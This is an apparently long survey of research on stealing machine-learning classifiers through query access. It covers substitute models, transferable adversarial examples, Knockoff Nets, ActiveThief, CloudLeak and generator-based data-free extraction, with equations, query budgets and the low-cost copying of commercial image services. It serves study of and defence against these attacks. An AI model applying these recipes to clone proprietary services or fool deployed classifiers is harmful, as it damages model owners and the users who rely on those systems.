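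Training the target on adversarial examples protected it from substitute-based attacks much better when those examples had a perturbation size (ε) of 0.3 rather than 0.15. After training at ε = 0.15, attacks at ε = 0.4 succeeded 43.29% of the time when crafted directly on the target and 71.25% of the time when crafted on a substitute. After training at ε = 0.3, substitute-based attacks succeeded 10.30% of the time at ε = 0.4 and 1.31% of the time at ε = 0.3.

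### Fooling a model without copying it

Two models can share weaknesses even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured this by splitting the MNIST training images into five parts and training a model on each. With a perturbation size of ε = 0.3, more than 94% of the adversarial examples made for one logistic regression model fooled the others. For neural networks, the share was at least 49%.

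The logistic regression substitute fooled Amazon's model, which was also a logistic regression, 96.19% of the time, barely more often than these unrelated models fooled one another. Much of that success may therefore have come from the shared task and model type, and little from what the substitute had learned about Amazon's model in particular. The unrelated models did have an advantage, because each was trained on 10,000 labelled images, while the substitute started with 100 images and got its labels from the target. Queries are therefore useful where labelled data are scarce, but for handwritten digits an attacker could have downloaded MNIST and trained a model without sending any.

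Decision trees were hard to copy but easy to fool. Neural-network substitutes matched a decision tree's labels on only 49% to 63% of test images, their lowest agreement with any of the five types of target. In a separate test, decision trees were the easiest type to fool, misclassifying at least 47.20% of the examples made for each type of model and 87.42% of those made for a logistic regression.

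Juuti and colleagues found an even wider gap between agreement and attack success on traffic signs. After about 110,000 queries, one substitute had an agreement score of only 0.396 out of 1, yet every adversarial example made with it fooled the target. With five real photographs per class and no synthetic images, the success rate was already 91%. There are 43 classes and any of the 42 wrong answers counts as a success, so the attacker only needs to push an image over the nearest boundary, while an accurate copy needs all the boundaries in the right places.

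These results suggest that an attacker who only wants to cause wrong answers needs much less agreement between the copy and the original model than thorough reconnaissance would require. Jagielski and colleagues later used agreement to judge copies made for reconnaissance.

### The method as a way of copying

Papernot and colleagues compared their query counts with those of Tramèr and colleagues, who had used 108,200 label queries to copy a network with 2,225 parameters. Papernot's group needed only 2,000 queries to train substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters, though they acknowledged that their copies were less accurate. The query counts alone overstate the method's advantage, because the earlier copies agreed with their targets on about 99% of inputs, while the digit substitutes trained with 3,600 queries agreed with a neural network on about 83%.

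Juuti and colleagues retested the method as a way to copy a model, using far more queries. They ensured that no physical sign had photographs in both the attacker's set and the test set, which the original experiment had not done. Their agreement score averages over classes, so rare signs count as much as common ones. They also measured how often the substitute's adversarial examples made the target predict a wrong class the attacker chose in advance. Each substitute in the table started from ten real images per class, and the attacks used 102,400 queries for digits and 110,880 for signs.

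| How the attacker makes new images | Digits: agreement | Digits: chosen wrong class | Signs: agreement | Signs: chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Steps towards randomly chosen classes | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random changes of colour | see below | see below | 62.5% | 27.5% |

The original method copied the digit classifier well but largely failed on traffic signs. Juuti and colleagues trace part of the problem to the synthetic images. If the substitute changes little between rounds, successive steps produce nearly the same images, and the new queries add hardly any information. On random inputs, agreement stopped rising after about 6,400 queries. Steps towards randomly chosen classes spread the images out more, and better training settings also helped. Random changes of brightness, the equivalent of colour changes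 for grey images, did worse than the original steps on digits. In a separate test with the better training settings, they reached 88.9% agreement and led to the chosen wrong class 6.4% of the time, against 96.0% and 28.3% for the original steps. For signs, the best method for copying was the worst for inducing a chosen error, so an attacker has to choose between the two goals.

The need for seed images also limits the method. The attacker needs real images from every class, and Papernot and colleagues used more of them for traffic signs because those images were larger, at 32 by 32 pixels in colour. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, ten seeds per class would make 10,000 images, and six doublings would bring the total to 640,000 queries. All the seeds except the trackpad digits came from the same collections as the target's training data, and the substitute built from the trackpad digits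 was 14 percentage points less accurate. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), which aims to copy what a model does for its users, lists partial access to the target's data among the stronger assumptions of earlier attacks.

Real images also produced much more agreement per query than synthetic ones. With well-chosen training settings, Juuti and colleagues reached 93% agreement on digits using only 500 real images, close to the 95.1% that the original method reached with 102,400 queries. On traffic signs, they reached 47% agreement with 2,150 real photographs, nearly three times the original method's score, using about a fiftieth as many queries.

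## Copying image classifiers with unrelated photographs, 2018 to 2019

A substitute model used only to craft images that fool its target can itself be wrong about many images. But someone who wants to stop paying for a service, or to sell a rival one, needs a copy that does the same task, such as identifying birds or grading eye scans, about as well as the original. The attacks of 2016 and 2017 offered no good way to copy a large image network this accurately without photographs like those in its training data. In 2018, two research groups tried using unrelated photographs, which anyone can download by the million.

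### One label each for three million photographs

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) started from adversarial examples, in which a slight change to an image makes a network misclassify it. They inferred that a network must give definite answers even for images far from its training data, and guessed that a second network could learn the task from such answers alone.

They gathered 3.42 million pictures from ImageNet and Microsoft COCO, another public collection of photographs, and discarded the labels. They sent each picture to the target and recorded only the predicted class. For the copy, they took a pretrained VGG-16, a standard image network, replaced its last layer with one with the right number of outputs, and fine-tuned it on the pictures and predicted classes for at most five passes. Their own targets were also VGG-16 networks, so those experiments do not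 show how well the method works on a different architecture.

One target recognised seven facial expressions, another sorted small pictures into nine classes of animals and vehicles, and a third detected pedestrian crossings in satellite images. For each task, the researchers also had a smaller set of relevant images from a different source than the target's training data. The table gives accuracy averaged over the classes.

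| Task | Target | Copy from unrelated images | Copy from relevant images | Copy from both | No copying: relevant images with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 87.4% | 82.5% |
| Animals and vehicles | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| Pedestrian crossings | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 92.8% |

The copies that learned only from unrelated images reached between 93.7% and 99.2% of their targets' accuracy. In the first task, the copy started from a network pretrained to recognise faces, so it did not have to learn what a face looks like from unrelated images. In the second, the images were not entirely unrelated, because ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles. The satellite images are a fairer test, since few ordinary photographs show a road from above, but a task with only two classes is also easy to copy.

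The relevant images were more useful with the target's labels than with the true ones. On animals and vehicles, they produced 90.0% accuracy with the target's labels and 82.1% with the true labels. Correia-Silva and colleagues concluded that copying the target's predictions, including its mistakes, may matter more than having correct labels. They also discarded more than 40% of the images so that the transfer set had the same mix of classes as the target's training data, but this did not help.

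The team then copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, which recognised expressions on faces. Customers on the cheapest paid tier were expected to give the position of the face, so the researchers marked the whole of each unrelated picture as a face. Labelling all 3.42 million pictures took almost four days and cost $342.07. The copy was 34.1% accurate on the team's test faces and the service was 35.1% accurate, which the paper reports as 97.3% of the service's performance.

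That ratio is weak evidence of a faithful copy, because the paper does not report how often the copy and the original agreed. The copy would also have been poor value for money. When the researchers sent 65,660 pictures of real faces instead, they paid $6.57 for a copy with 35.4% accuracy. Their own network, trained on the same faces with true labels and no queries, had scored 82.5% on the same test.

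### What the attacker in Knockoff Nets does not know

*Copycat CNN* tested its method only on tasks with nine classes or fewer, and suggested trying it on hundreds or thousands. Orekondy and colleagues did so a few months later with an attack they called Knockoff Nets. They also tried Tramèr and colleagues' approach on the same targets, but the resulting copies did no better than guessing.

The attacker does not know the target model's architecture, its training settings, the images used to train or test it, or what its classes mean. For each image, the target returns a list of probabilities, and the attacker cannot tell whether the 14th number stands for a species of sparrow or a stage of eye disease. The attacker still aims to build a copy that does well on the target's task.

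The four targets were ResNet-34 networks, another standard design, which the researchers had pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for one task each:

- Caltech256 sorts pictures into 256 categories of general objects.
- CUBS200 identifies 200 species of bird.
- Indoor67 recognises 67 kinds of indoor scene, such as a gym.
- Diabetic5 grades diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale from images of the retina.

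The attacker's images came from one of three pools. The first was the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, in 1,000 categories, and the second was 550,000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection gathered from Flickr. The third combined both with the training images of all four targets, to imitate an attacker who has every image there is. For comparison, the researchers also trained copies on the target's own training images.

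The first two pools, ImageNet and OpenImages, shared more categories with some targets than with others. ImageNet contains 42% of the general object categories, 15% of the indoor scenes, 1% of the bird species and none of the retina grades. The figures for OpenImages are similar.

### Random and adaptive selection

The simplest way to use a pool is to draw images at random, but an attacker copying the bird classifier would then waste many queries on dogs and kitchens. Orekondy and colleagues therefore also designed a policy that learns during the attack which kinds of image are worth sending. The policy requires every image in the pool to have a category, though the categories need not correspond to the target's classes. The researchers arranged the categories in a tree, and for ImageNet they grouped the 1,000 categories into 30 clusters by visual similarity.

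At every step, the policy walks down the tree, picking a branch at random with probabilities that depend on a score for each branch, and sends images from the category where it ends up. It then computes a reward r from the target's answers and updates the score H of the category z it has just used:

H(z) ← H(z) + α · (r − r̄) · (1 − π(z))

Here r̄ is the average reward over recent steps, π(z) is the policy's probability of picking z, and α is one divided by the number of times the policy has picked z so far. When a category's reward is above average, its score rises and the policy picks it more often.

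The reward can have up to three parts. Suppose the target gives an image probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

- Certainty is the highest probability minus the second highest, here 0.5. A target is often surer about images like those it was trained on.
- Diversity adds up the amounts by which each probability exceeds its recent average. If recent answers averaged 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the diversity is 0.3. This stops the policy from sending one easy class for ever.
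- Loss is the cross-entropy between the target's answer and the copy's. A high loss marks images from which the copy still has something to learn.

The policy rescales each part to a range of 0 to 1 before adding the parts together. After finishing the queries, the attacker trains the copy again on the whole transfer set.

The next table shows accuracy on the target's test images. In the pool columns, the first figure is for random selection and the second for the adaptive policy, both after 60,000 queries.

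| Target | Target's accuracy | Copy, ImageNet | Copy, OpenImages | Copy, combined pool | Copy, target's own training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 78.8% | 75.4% / 76.2% | 73.6% / 74.2% | 76.6% / 82.7% | 82.6% |
| CUBS200 | 76.5% | 68.0% / 69.7% | 65.6% / 70.1% | 68.3% / 74.7% | 70.3% |
| Indoor67 | 74.9% | 66.5% / 69.9% | 69.9% / 70.2% | 68.3% / 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Diabetic5 | 58.1% | 47.7% / 44.6% | 47.0% / 47.7% | 48.9% / 48.3% | 54.3% |

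Copies trained on random photographs from ImageNet or OpenImages reached 81% to 96% of their targets' accuracy. Copying the bird classifier was more impressive than copying the general-object classifier, because the attacker's photographs included almost none of the species it identifies, though ImageNet does contain other birds. Only the retina classifier had no overlap with the attacker's photographs. Its copy reached 82% of the target's accuracy, but guessing among five equally common grades would already be right 20% of the time. The copy achieved about 73% of the target's improvement over guessing.

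Two of the copies were more accurate than their targets when the pool contained the right images. Orekondy and colleagues attribute such gains to soft labels, which reduce a network's overconfidence on its training examples.

The adaptive policy saved the most queries when the pool included the target's own images. On the bird classifier, it reached 68.3% accuracy with 10,000 queries, while random selection needed 60,000. With a foreign pool, the gain was usually small. The paper's best example is again the bird classifier, where the policy needed two thirds as many OpenImages queries as random selection to reach 57%. The policy failed on the retina classifier, lowering accuracy with two of the three pools. That target classified every image with high confidence, so the certainty reward was no help in separating useful images from useless ones. These results slightly overstate the policy's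 advantage, because the researchers used the combination of rewards that had worked best in each setting, which was certainty alone for the combined pool and all three rewards for the foreign pools.

Rewarding uncertainty did worse than rewarding certainty. In ordinary active learning, a person labels selected images to train a model, and the images the model is uncertain about are often the most useful to label. Here, the target model was usually uncertain about an image because the image was unrelated to the task.

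In the attack on the bird classifier, the ImageNet categories that the policy learned to select more often included goldfinch, house finch and indigo bunting. An attacker who started without knowing what any of the 200 outputs meant could have worked out from these categories that the target classified birds.

On the general object task, Orekondy and colleagues copied a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, using seven different network architectures for each. Using either design to copy the other worked about as well as using it to copy its own design. AlexNet, the simplest network, produced the least accurate copies, and the largest networks produced the most accurate.

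### A face-analysis service for $30

The researchers also copied a commercial service that reports characteristics of faces. Image services at the time charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, and making the copy took about $30 worth of queries.

This attack was easier than the one in the main experiments. The researchers knew what the outputs meant, and they sent only faces, because the service returned nothing for an image without one. They drew the images at random from 220,000 pictures of celebrities or from 98,000 faces they had cropped from OpenImages.

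The copies were hard to judge because the researchers had no access to the company's test data. They sent about 5,000 images to the service, checked its answers by hand and used the results as a test set for each image source. On these sets, the copies were 76% to 82% as accurate as the service. The more varied OpenImages faces produced the better copy, at 82% on both sets, and a larger network did not help. Because the test labels began as the service's own answers, these figures measure how well the copies matched the service more than how often either was right.

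### Why photographs of other things work

A classifier produces an output for any image, even one that fits none of its classes. Given a photograph of a kitchen, a network trained to recognize 200 species of bird still divides its probability among those species, using the same parameters as it would for a sparrow. Equation solving worked for the same reason, since a logistic regression applies the same weights to every input, even one that no real customer would send.

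Nobody can solve for the parameters of a ResNet-34 in this way, but its outputs for the kitchen photograph still depend on them. The network's early layers respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, which appear in photographs of both kitchens and birds. Suppose the target gives the kitchen a probability of 0.06 for one species and 0.01 for another. Neither is a sensible description of a kitchen, but the ratio shows which species the target favors for that mixture of features. With enough such outputs, the copy learns where the target's boundaries between species lie, and a photograph of a real bird then falls on the correct side of most of them. Orekondy and colleagues found that when the pool lacked a class, such as Homer Simpson in the general object task, the stored pictures did not match their labels, but the copy still did well on relevant images.

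Hinton, Vinyals and Dean had seen something similar in 2015, when their small network recognised most handwritten threes without having trained on any. Distillation researchers also trained students on unrelated public images. However, one such method, *DeGAN*, discussed in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022), needed the teacher's gradients, which a query interface does not provide.

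Soft labels provide more information per query, because each answer from the bird classifier then contains 199 independent numbers instead of the name of one species. *DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on marking models so that owners can trace copies, tested different values of Hinton and colleagues' temperature. Softer answers generally produced more accurate copies, up to a point.

However, *Copycat CNN* succeeded with hard labels, so soft labels cannot be essential. An attacker learns from a hard label which side of a boundary an image falls on, but not how far the image is from it. That may be enough to trace the boundaries when there are only a few classes and more than three million images.

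Pretraining probably also explains much of the attack's success. In the main Knockoff Nets experiments, the target and the copy both started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which already extract similar features from a photograph. The copy then has to learn how the target combines those features, and it can learn this from almost any varied set of photographs. If this explanation is right, the attack should be weaker against a target trained from scratch.

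### Conditions that weaken the attack

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues tested that condition and several others. They first repeated the attack as published, sending 100,000 random ImageNet photographs to ResNet-34 targets. They kept three of the original tasks and added the traffic signs from earlier extraction research and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The copies were 53.5% to 94.8% accurate, which broadly confirmed the original results.

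They then replaced two of the pretrained targets with smaller networks that they trained from scratch. The pretrained traffic-sign classifier had been 98.1% accurate, and its copy 94.8%. The smaller replacement was 91.5% accurate, but its copy was only 54.5% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the smaller target was 84.5% accurate and its copy 61.4%.

The paper's results suggest that pretraining explains this loss, although its introduction attributes it to a difference in architecture. A pretrained VGG-16 that copied the pretrained ResNet-34 targets still reached 90.1% on traffic signs and 82.9% on CIFAR-10. But the targets trained from scratch also had far fewer layers and a different training procedure, so the experiment cannot isolate one cause.

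Another test compared an attacker who receives every probability with one who receives only the predicted class. Even the copies made with every probability were mostly less accurate here than in the repeat of the original experiment, so the last two columns below are comparable only with each other.

| Target | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy, repeat of original attack | Copy, all probabilities | Copy, predicted class only |
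|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Retina images | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

Atli and colleagues link the loss to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more when there are more alternatives. The two targets with 200 classes or more did lose the most, but the others fit this pattern less well. CIFAR-10, with ten classes, lost 17.5 points, while the traffic signs, with 43, lost less than one. Hard labels can still be useful for CIFAR-10's classes. *Copycat CNN* reached 94.0% on nine of the ten with hard labels, but it used 34 times as many images.

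The accuracy of the copies depended on the choice of images. When Atli and colleagues used retina images to copy the other four targets, accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%. Retina images look much alike, so they probably exercise only a small part of what a general classifier can do. Even ImageNet covered some classes badly. The CIFAR-10 target rarely labelled an ImageNet photograph "deer" or "horse", and the copy was 11 points less accurate than the target on deer and 17 on horses, but only two on cars. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) reports the same imbalance when medical classifiers label images from outside their field.

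Unrelated photographs also make the attacker easy to detect on most tasks. Atli and colleagues built a filter that compares each query with the target's training data. On four of the five tasks, it caught 93% to 99% of the attacker's ImageNet photographs and accepted 93% to 99% of legitimate images. It worked poorly on the fifth task, recognizing general objects, because legitimate users of that classifier also send ordinary photographs. There it caught 63% of the attacker's queries and rejected 44% of legitimate ones.

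The filter protects a model only against an attacker who lacks the kind of images the model classifies. A company that sells a bird classifier will normally say what it does, and its customers can easily find bird photographs. Atli and colleagues therefore concluded that a realistic attacker could copy a complex model without being detected. They did not test this by running the attack, but the combined-pool results of Orekondy and colleagues suggest that such a copy could be accurate. Their bird copy came within two points of its target's accuracy when the pool included photographs of the right birds.

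### Knockoff Nets as a baseline

Researchers still use Knockoff Nets to test defences. *MISLEADER* (2025) reports that its copies of undefended targets were 90.18% accurate on handwritten digits, 85.39% on CIFAR-10 and 53.04% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. *DeepTracer* reports a two-stage attack, in which the first copy became the target for a second. The original target was 85.71% accurate and the first copy 81.37%, while the second copy was almost as accurate as the first, at 81.05%.

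The method has lasted partly because it needs few queries. According to *DivQAT* (2025), later attacks that generate their own images usually succeed but need millions of queries. *CREDIT* (2026) includes random selection as a "weaker but still realistic adversary".

Recent results reported under the name Knockoff Nets do not always involve unrelated photographs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses the adaptive version with the loss reward, but takes the attacker's inputs from the same dataset as the target's training data, setting aside 20% of that dataset for the attack. It also balances these inputs by the class the target predicted, a remedy that Atli and colleagues had expected a realistic attacker to try. Both choices give the attacker an advantage that the 2018 attacker did not have.

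## Choosing or generating the queries, 2019 to 2021

The adaptive policy in Knockoff Nets learned which kinds of photograph were worth sending. However, it needed a category for every photograph, and it usually saved few queries when the photographs were unrelated. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried two other ways to learn more from each query. Some ranked a pool of unlabelled inputs by how much the copy could learn from them. Others trained a second network to generate the inputs, so they didn't need a pool.

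### Active learning

Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies which examples to label when there are too many to label them all. A hospital, for instance, may have a million scans and a radiologist with time to label a thousand. Active learning methods usually choose a few examples at a time, based on the labels so far.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that an imitation attack has the same structure as active learning. In active learning, a learner sends inputs to an "oracle", which returns their labels, and tries to approximate the oracle's labelling function from as few answers as possible. In an attack, the target model is the oracle, and the attacker pays a fee for each answer instead of using the time of a human labeller such as a radiologist.

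Choosing the inputs can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a classifier. Suppose a classifier flags every number above some threshold between 0 and 1. A learner given labels for randomly drawn numbers needs on the order of 1,000 to place the threshold to within a thousandth. A learner who picks the numbers can halve the interval containing the threshold with each query, and needs ten. Lowd and Meek's spammer found a filter's boundary this way. For a linear classifier with d features and a permitted error of ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d/ε if they are random, and roughly as d · log(1/ε) if they are chosen and the data follow certain well-behaved distributions.

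In pool-based active learning, the learner picks queries from a fixed collection of real inputs, while in query synthesis, another form of active learning, it can make up any input. A person can't sensibly label some made-up inputs, such as a picture of static, but a model returns an output for any input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore treated query synthesis as the closest match to an attacker's position.

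They used existing query-synthesis algorithms to copy most of their linear classifiers from class labels alone. Each copy cost $0.09, or about 900 queries at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. On kernel support vector machines, whose boundaries can curve, a modified version of Tramèr and colleagues' retraining method improved on the original by a factor of 5 to 224. But the theory covers simple models, and there was no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

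### ActiveThief: picking from a pool

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, tested pool-based selection on neural networks. Their pool for image classifiers was 120,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs without their categories, and for text classifiers it was 89,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The attack works in rounds:

1. Send a random sample from the pool to the target and record the labels.
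2. Train the copy from scratch on all the labels collected so far.
3. Run the copy on the rest of the pool, which costs nothing.
4. Use the copy's outputs to choose the next batch, send it to the target, and go back to step 2.

Pal and colleagues compared several rules for step 4. The uncertainty rule picks the inputs on which the copy's class probabilities cₖ have the highest entropy, −Σ cₖ log cₖ. For three classes, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80, and probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.08, so the rule picks the second input first. The target's uncertainty had proved a poor guide in Knockoff Nets, but this rule uses the copy's uncertainty.

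The uncertainty rule can pick a thousand nearly identical inputs. The k-centre rule instead selects for variety. It treats each input's list of probabilities as a point in space and the inputs already labelled as centres. It then picks the input whose nearest centre is farthest away, makes that input a centre too, and repeats.

Under the boundary rule, the attacker calculates the smallest change to each image that would make the copy switch its answer, then sends the original versions of the images that need the least change. Pal and colleagues also combined the two rules, using the boundary rule to make a shortlist and the k-centre rule to remove near-duplicates from it. They left the boundary rule out of the text experiments because the method for finding small changes is hard to apply to words.

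The table shows how often the copy agreed with the target on the target's test data when the target returned only class labels and both models had the same architecture. The text tasks were judging whether short film-review extracts (MR) and full film reviews (IMDB) were favourable, and sorting news stories by topic (AG News).

| Task | 10,000 queries: random | 10,000: k-centre | 30,000: random | 30,000: uncertainty | 30,000: k-centre | 30,000: boundary and k-centre | Whole pool |
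|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.64% | 95.80% | 97.36% | 97.38% | 97.95% | 98.18% | 98.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.75% | 64.20% | 76.82% | 76.75% | 78.26% | 78.36% | 84.99% |
| Traffic signs | 67.72% | 70.89% | 83.84% | 85.49% | 85.93% | 86.71% | 93.68% |
| MR | 76.45% | 77.12% | 82.36% | 83.49% | 83.96% | – | 86.21% |
| IMDB | 71.67% | 77.67% | 79.23% | 82.17% | 82.90% | – | 86.38% |
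| AG News | 74.51% | 75.87% | 84.20% | 87.04% | 85.96% | – | 90.07% |

With 30,000 queries, the k-centre rule beat random choice on every task, but only by 0.6 to 3.7 points. On news stories it needed 20,000 queries to match what random choice achieved with 30,000, a useful saving but far smaller than the gap between 1,000 and ten. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since random selection on IMDB scored 78.79% with 15,000 queries but 74.70% with 20,000, and more data should not make a copy worse.

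Pal and colleagues emphasise a larger gain, an average 3.4-fold improvement in agreement over uniform random noise. A 2019 preprint of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, reports the improvement as 4.70-fold for images and 2.11-fold for text. But most of the gain comes from using real photographs and sentences instead of noise, since random selection from the same pool achieves nearly all of it.

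The form of the answers mattered more than the selection rule. With 10,000 queries and the best rule, receiving probabilities instead of hard labels raised agreement from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on traffic signs. The traffic-sign copy trained on probabilities was slightly better than any copy that used 30,000 hard labels, so on this task probabilities helped about as much as tripling the number of queries.

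For text, the copy's architecture hardly mattered. When Pal and colleagues used the whole pool to copy the news classifier, a convolutional network, a copy of the same type matched its labels on 90.07% of stories, and a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, matched them on 92.62%. For making adversarial examples, the way queries were selected mattered little on two of the three image tasks. On traffic signs, adversarial examples made with copies trained on random photographs fooled the target 93.41% of the time, compared with 93.83% for the best selection rule. The difference was larger on digits, where random choice achieved 49.77% and the boundary rule 59.55%.

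### CloudLeak: altering images to sit near the boundary

In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) altered each image in the attacker's pool until it lay close to the copy's decision boundary before sending it to the target. Their justification starts from a linear classifier, whose boundary in p dimensions is a flat surface. Slightly more than p points on that surface are enough to determine its position, while far more are needed if the points are scattered at random. This argument requires points on the target's boundary, but the attacker can only find points on the copy's. The method therefore also depends on the two boundaries being similar, the same assumption that underlies the transfer of adversarial examples.

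Yu and colleagues tried several existing ways to make adversarial examples and designed one of their own, FeatureFool. It takes an image x and a guide image t from a different class, and searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

d(x′, x) + λ · max( D(φ(x′), φ(t)) − D(φ(x′), φ(x)) + M, 0 )

Here φ gives the features from one of the copy's hidden layers, d measures the difference between two images, D the difference between two sets of features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps x′ looking like x. The second falls to zero once the features of x′ are closer to the guide's than to the original's by a margin M. A small M leaves the image just over the boundary, and a larger one pushes it further into the other class.

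Yu and colleagues made the copies by retraining only the last few layers of pretrained networks. Their targets included two classifiers they had trained through Microsoft's image service and two ready-made services run by Clarifai and Face++. The table shows the results at the largest query budgets.

| Service and task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy, unaltered images | Copy, FeatureFool images |
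|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.93% | 70.03% | 76.05% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.69% | 79.22% | 88.14% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.10% | 76.10% | 91.60% |
| Face++, facial expressions | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.10% | 58.10% | 70.76% |

Altering the images raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points, far more than selection had achieved in ActiveThief. The difference was larger on traffic signs at a mid-sized budget of 1,290 queries, where unaltered images gave 45.30% and altered ones 66.91%. FeatureFool was not essential, since an older method, the Carlini-Wagner attack, did slightly better than it on flowers (89.20%) and facial expressions (71.19%). Papernot and colleagues' synthetic images reached 81.76% on flowers with the same number of queries, 2,550.

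These attacks used very few queries, but the attacker started with real images of the right kind: flowers for the flower classifier and 4,900 posed portraits for the expression classifier. The pictures used to train and test the copy of Clarifai's service all came from GitHub, so the test was easier than one on customers' images would have been.

### How much came from the queries?

An attacker who already has suitable images and a pretrained network can train a fairly accurate model without querying any target. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that most of the reported success of extraction attacks comes from the data the attacker already has, so experiments overstate the threat. It bases this partly on a comparison with active learning. If copying a model and active learning are the same problem, a method that works well for one should work equally well for the other, yet papers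 on active learning report less impressive results than papers on extraction in similar settings.

Some earlier results support the objection. The networks that Correia-Silva and colleagues trained without any queries, on relevant images with true labels, were only 3 to 13 points less accurate than the targets. CloudLeak's table does not include networks trained this way, so it does not show how much of each copy's accuracy came from the service's answers. The comparison between altered and unaltered images avoids this problem because both used the same starting data. It shows that better queries helped, but an attacker without that data could not have made those queries.

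*ALDEN* (2026) uses active learning to extract private documents instead of a model. It targets retrieval-augmented systems, in which a language model looks up passages in a document store before it answers.

### A generator that looks for disagreement

Testing what queries can do alone requires an attacker who starts with no images. Such an attacker can query with random noise, which works surprisingly well on easy tasks. *Data-Free Model Extraction* reports over 84% accuracy for a copy made using only random queries to a classifier for SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house numbers. But in *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) found that a copy trained using noise scored 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing.

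Both papers replace the noise with a generator, a network G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The attacker trains the generator and the copy against each other. The copy C learns to match the target V on the generator's images, and the generator learns to make images on which the two still differ:

min over C, max over G: E[ L( V(G(z)), C(G(z)) ) ]

E is the average over random z, and L measures the disagreement between the target's answer and the copy's. As the copy learns to handle one sort of image, the two answers stop differing on it, and the generator has to produce another sort. This resembles a generative adversarial network, the standard design of the time for making realistic pictures, but the generator is not rewarded for realism. A generated image can look like coloured static, as long as the target and the copy label it differently.

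In *MAZE*, the measure of disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ vₖ log(vₖ / cₖ). It equals the cross-entropy minus the lowest value the cross-entropy can take, so it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. *Data-Free Model Extraction* argues that this is a poor choice for the generator, because the slope of the divergence shrinks towards zero as the copy improves, giving the generator less and less guidance about which queries to generate. The paper instead applies Σ |vₖ − cₖ| to the logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, because the slope of an absolute difference does not shrink as the difference gets smaller.

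A service normally returns probabilities, but the attacker can recover the logits from them almost exactly. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus an unknown constant, which is the same for every class. In the tested networks the logits averaged nearly zero, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes the constant. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have logarithms of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, with a mean of −1.42, and the recovered logits are 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. On CIFAR-10, the full method produced a copy with 88.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76.7% with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and to 73.2% with logarithms that still contained the constant.

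### Estimating a gradient from answers

Training the copy is straightforward, because the attacker can calculate how each of its parameters affects the loss. Training the generator to make images that cause more disagreement is harder, because the attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the disagreement, and that depends partly on the target's hidden parameters.

Kariyappa and colleagues split the calculation with the chain rule:

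∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

The second factor is the effect of the generator's parameters θ on the image x, which the attacker can compute exactly. The attacker needs queries only for the first factor, the effect of the image on the disagreement. This saves many queries because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a generator can have millions of parameters.

The attacker estimates the first factor by nudging the image and seeing what happens. Choose a random direction u of length 1, move the image a tiny distance ε along it, and compare the disagreement before and after. With m random directions and d numbers in the image, the estimate is

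(1/m) · Σ d · [ L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x) ] / ε · uᵢ

An estimate that uses m directions takes m + 1 queries, one for the original image and one for the image nudged in each direction. Kariyappa and colleagues mostly used m = 10, so each estimate took 11 queries. Testing each of the image's 3,072 numbers separately would take 3,073.

In each round of *MAZE*, the attacker uses 1,408 queries to make one estimate for each of 128 images, then another 640 to train the copy on five fresh batches of 128 images. More than two thirds of these 2,048 queries are for the generator. A budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,600 rounds. The attacker also retrains the copy on stored answers from earlier rounds, which needs no new queries. This raised accuracy by 7.3% on average, because the copy otherwise tends to become less accurate on images the generator has stopped making.

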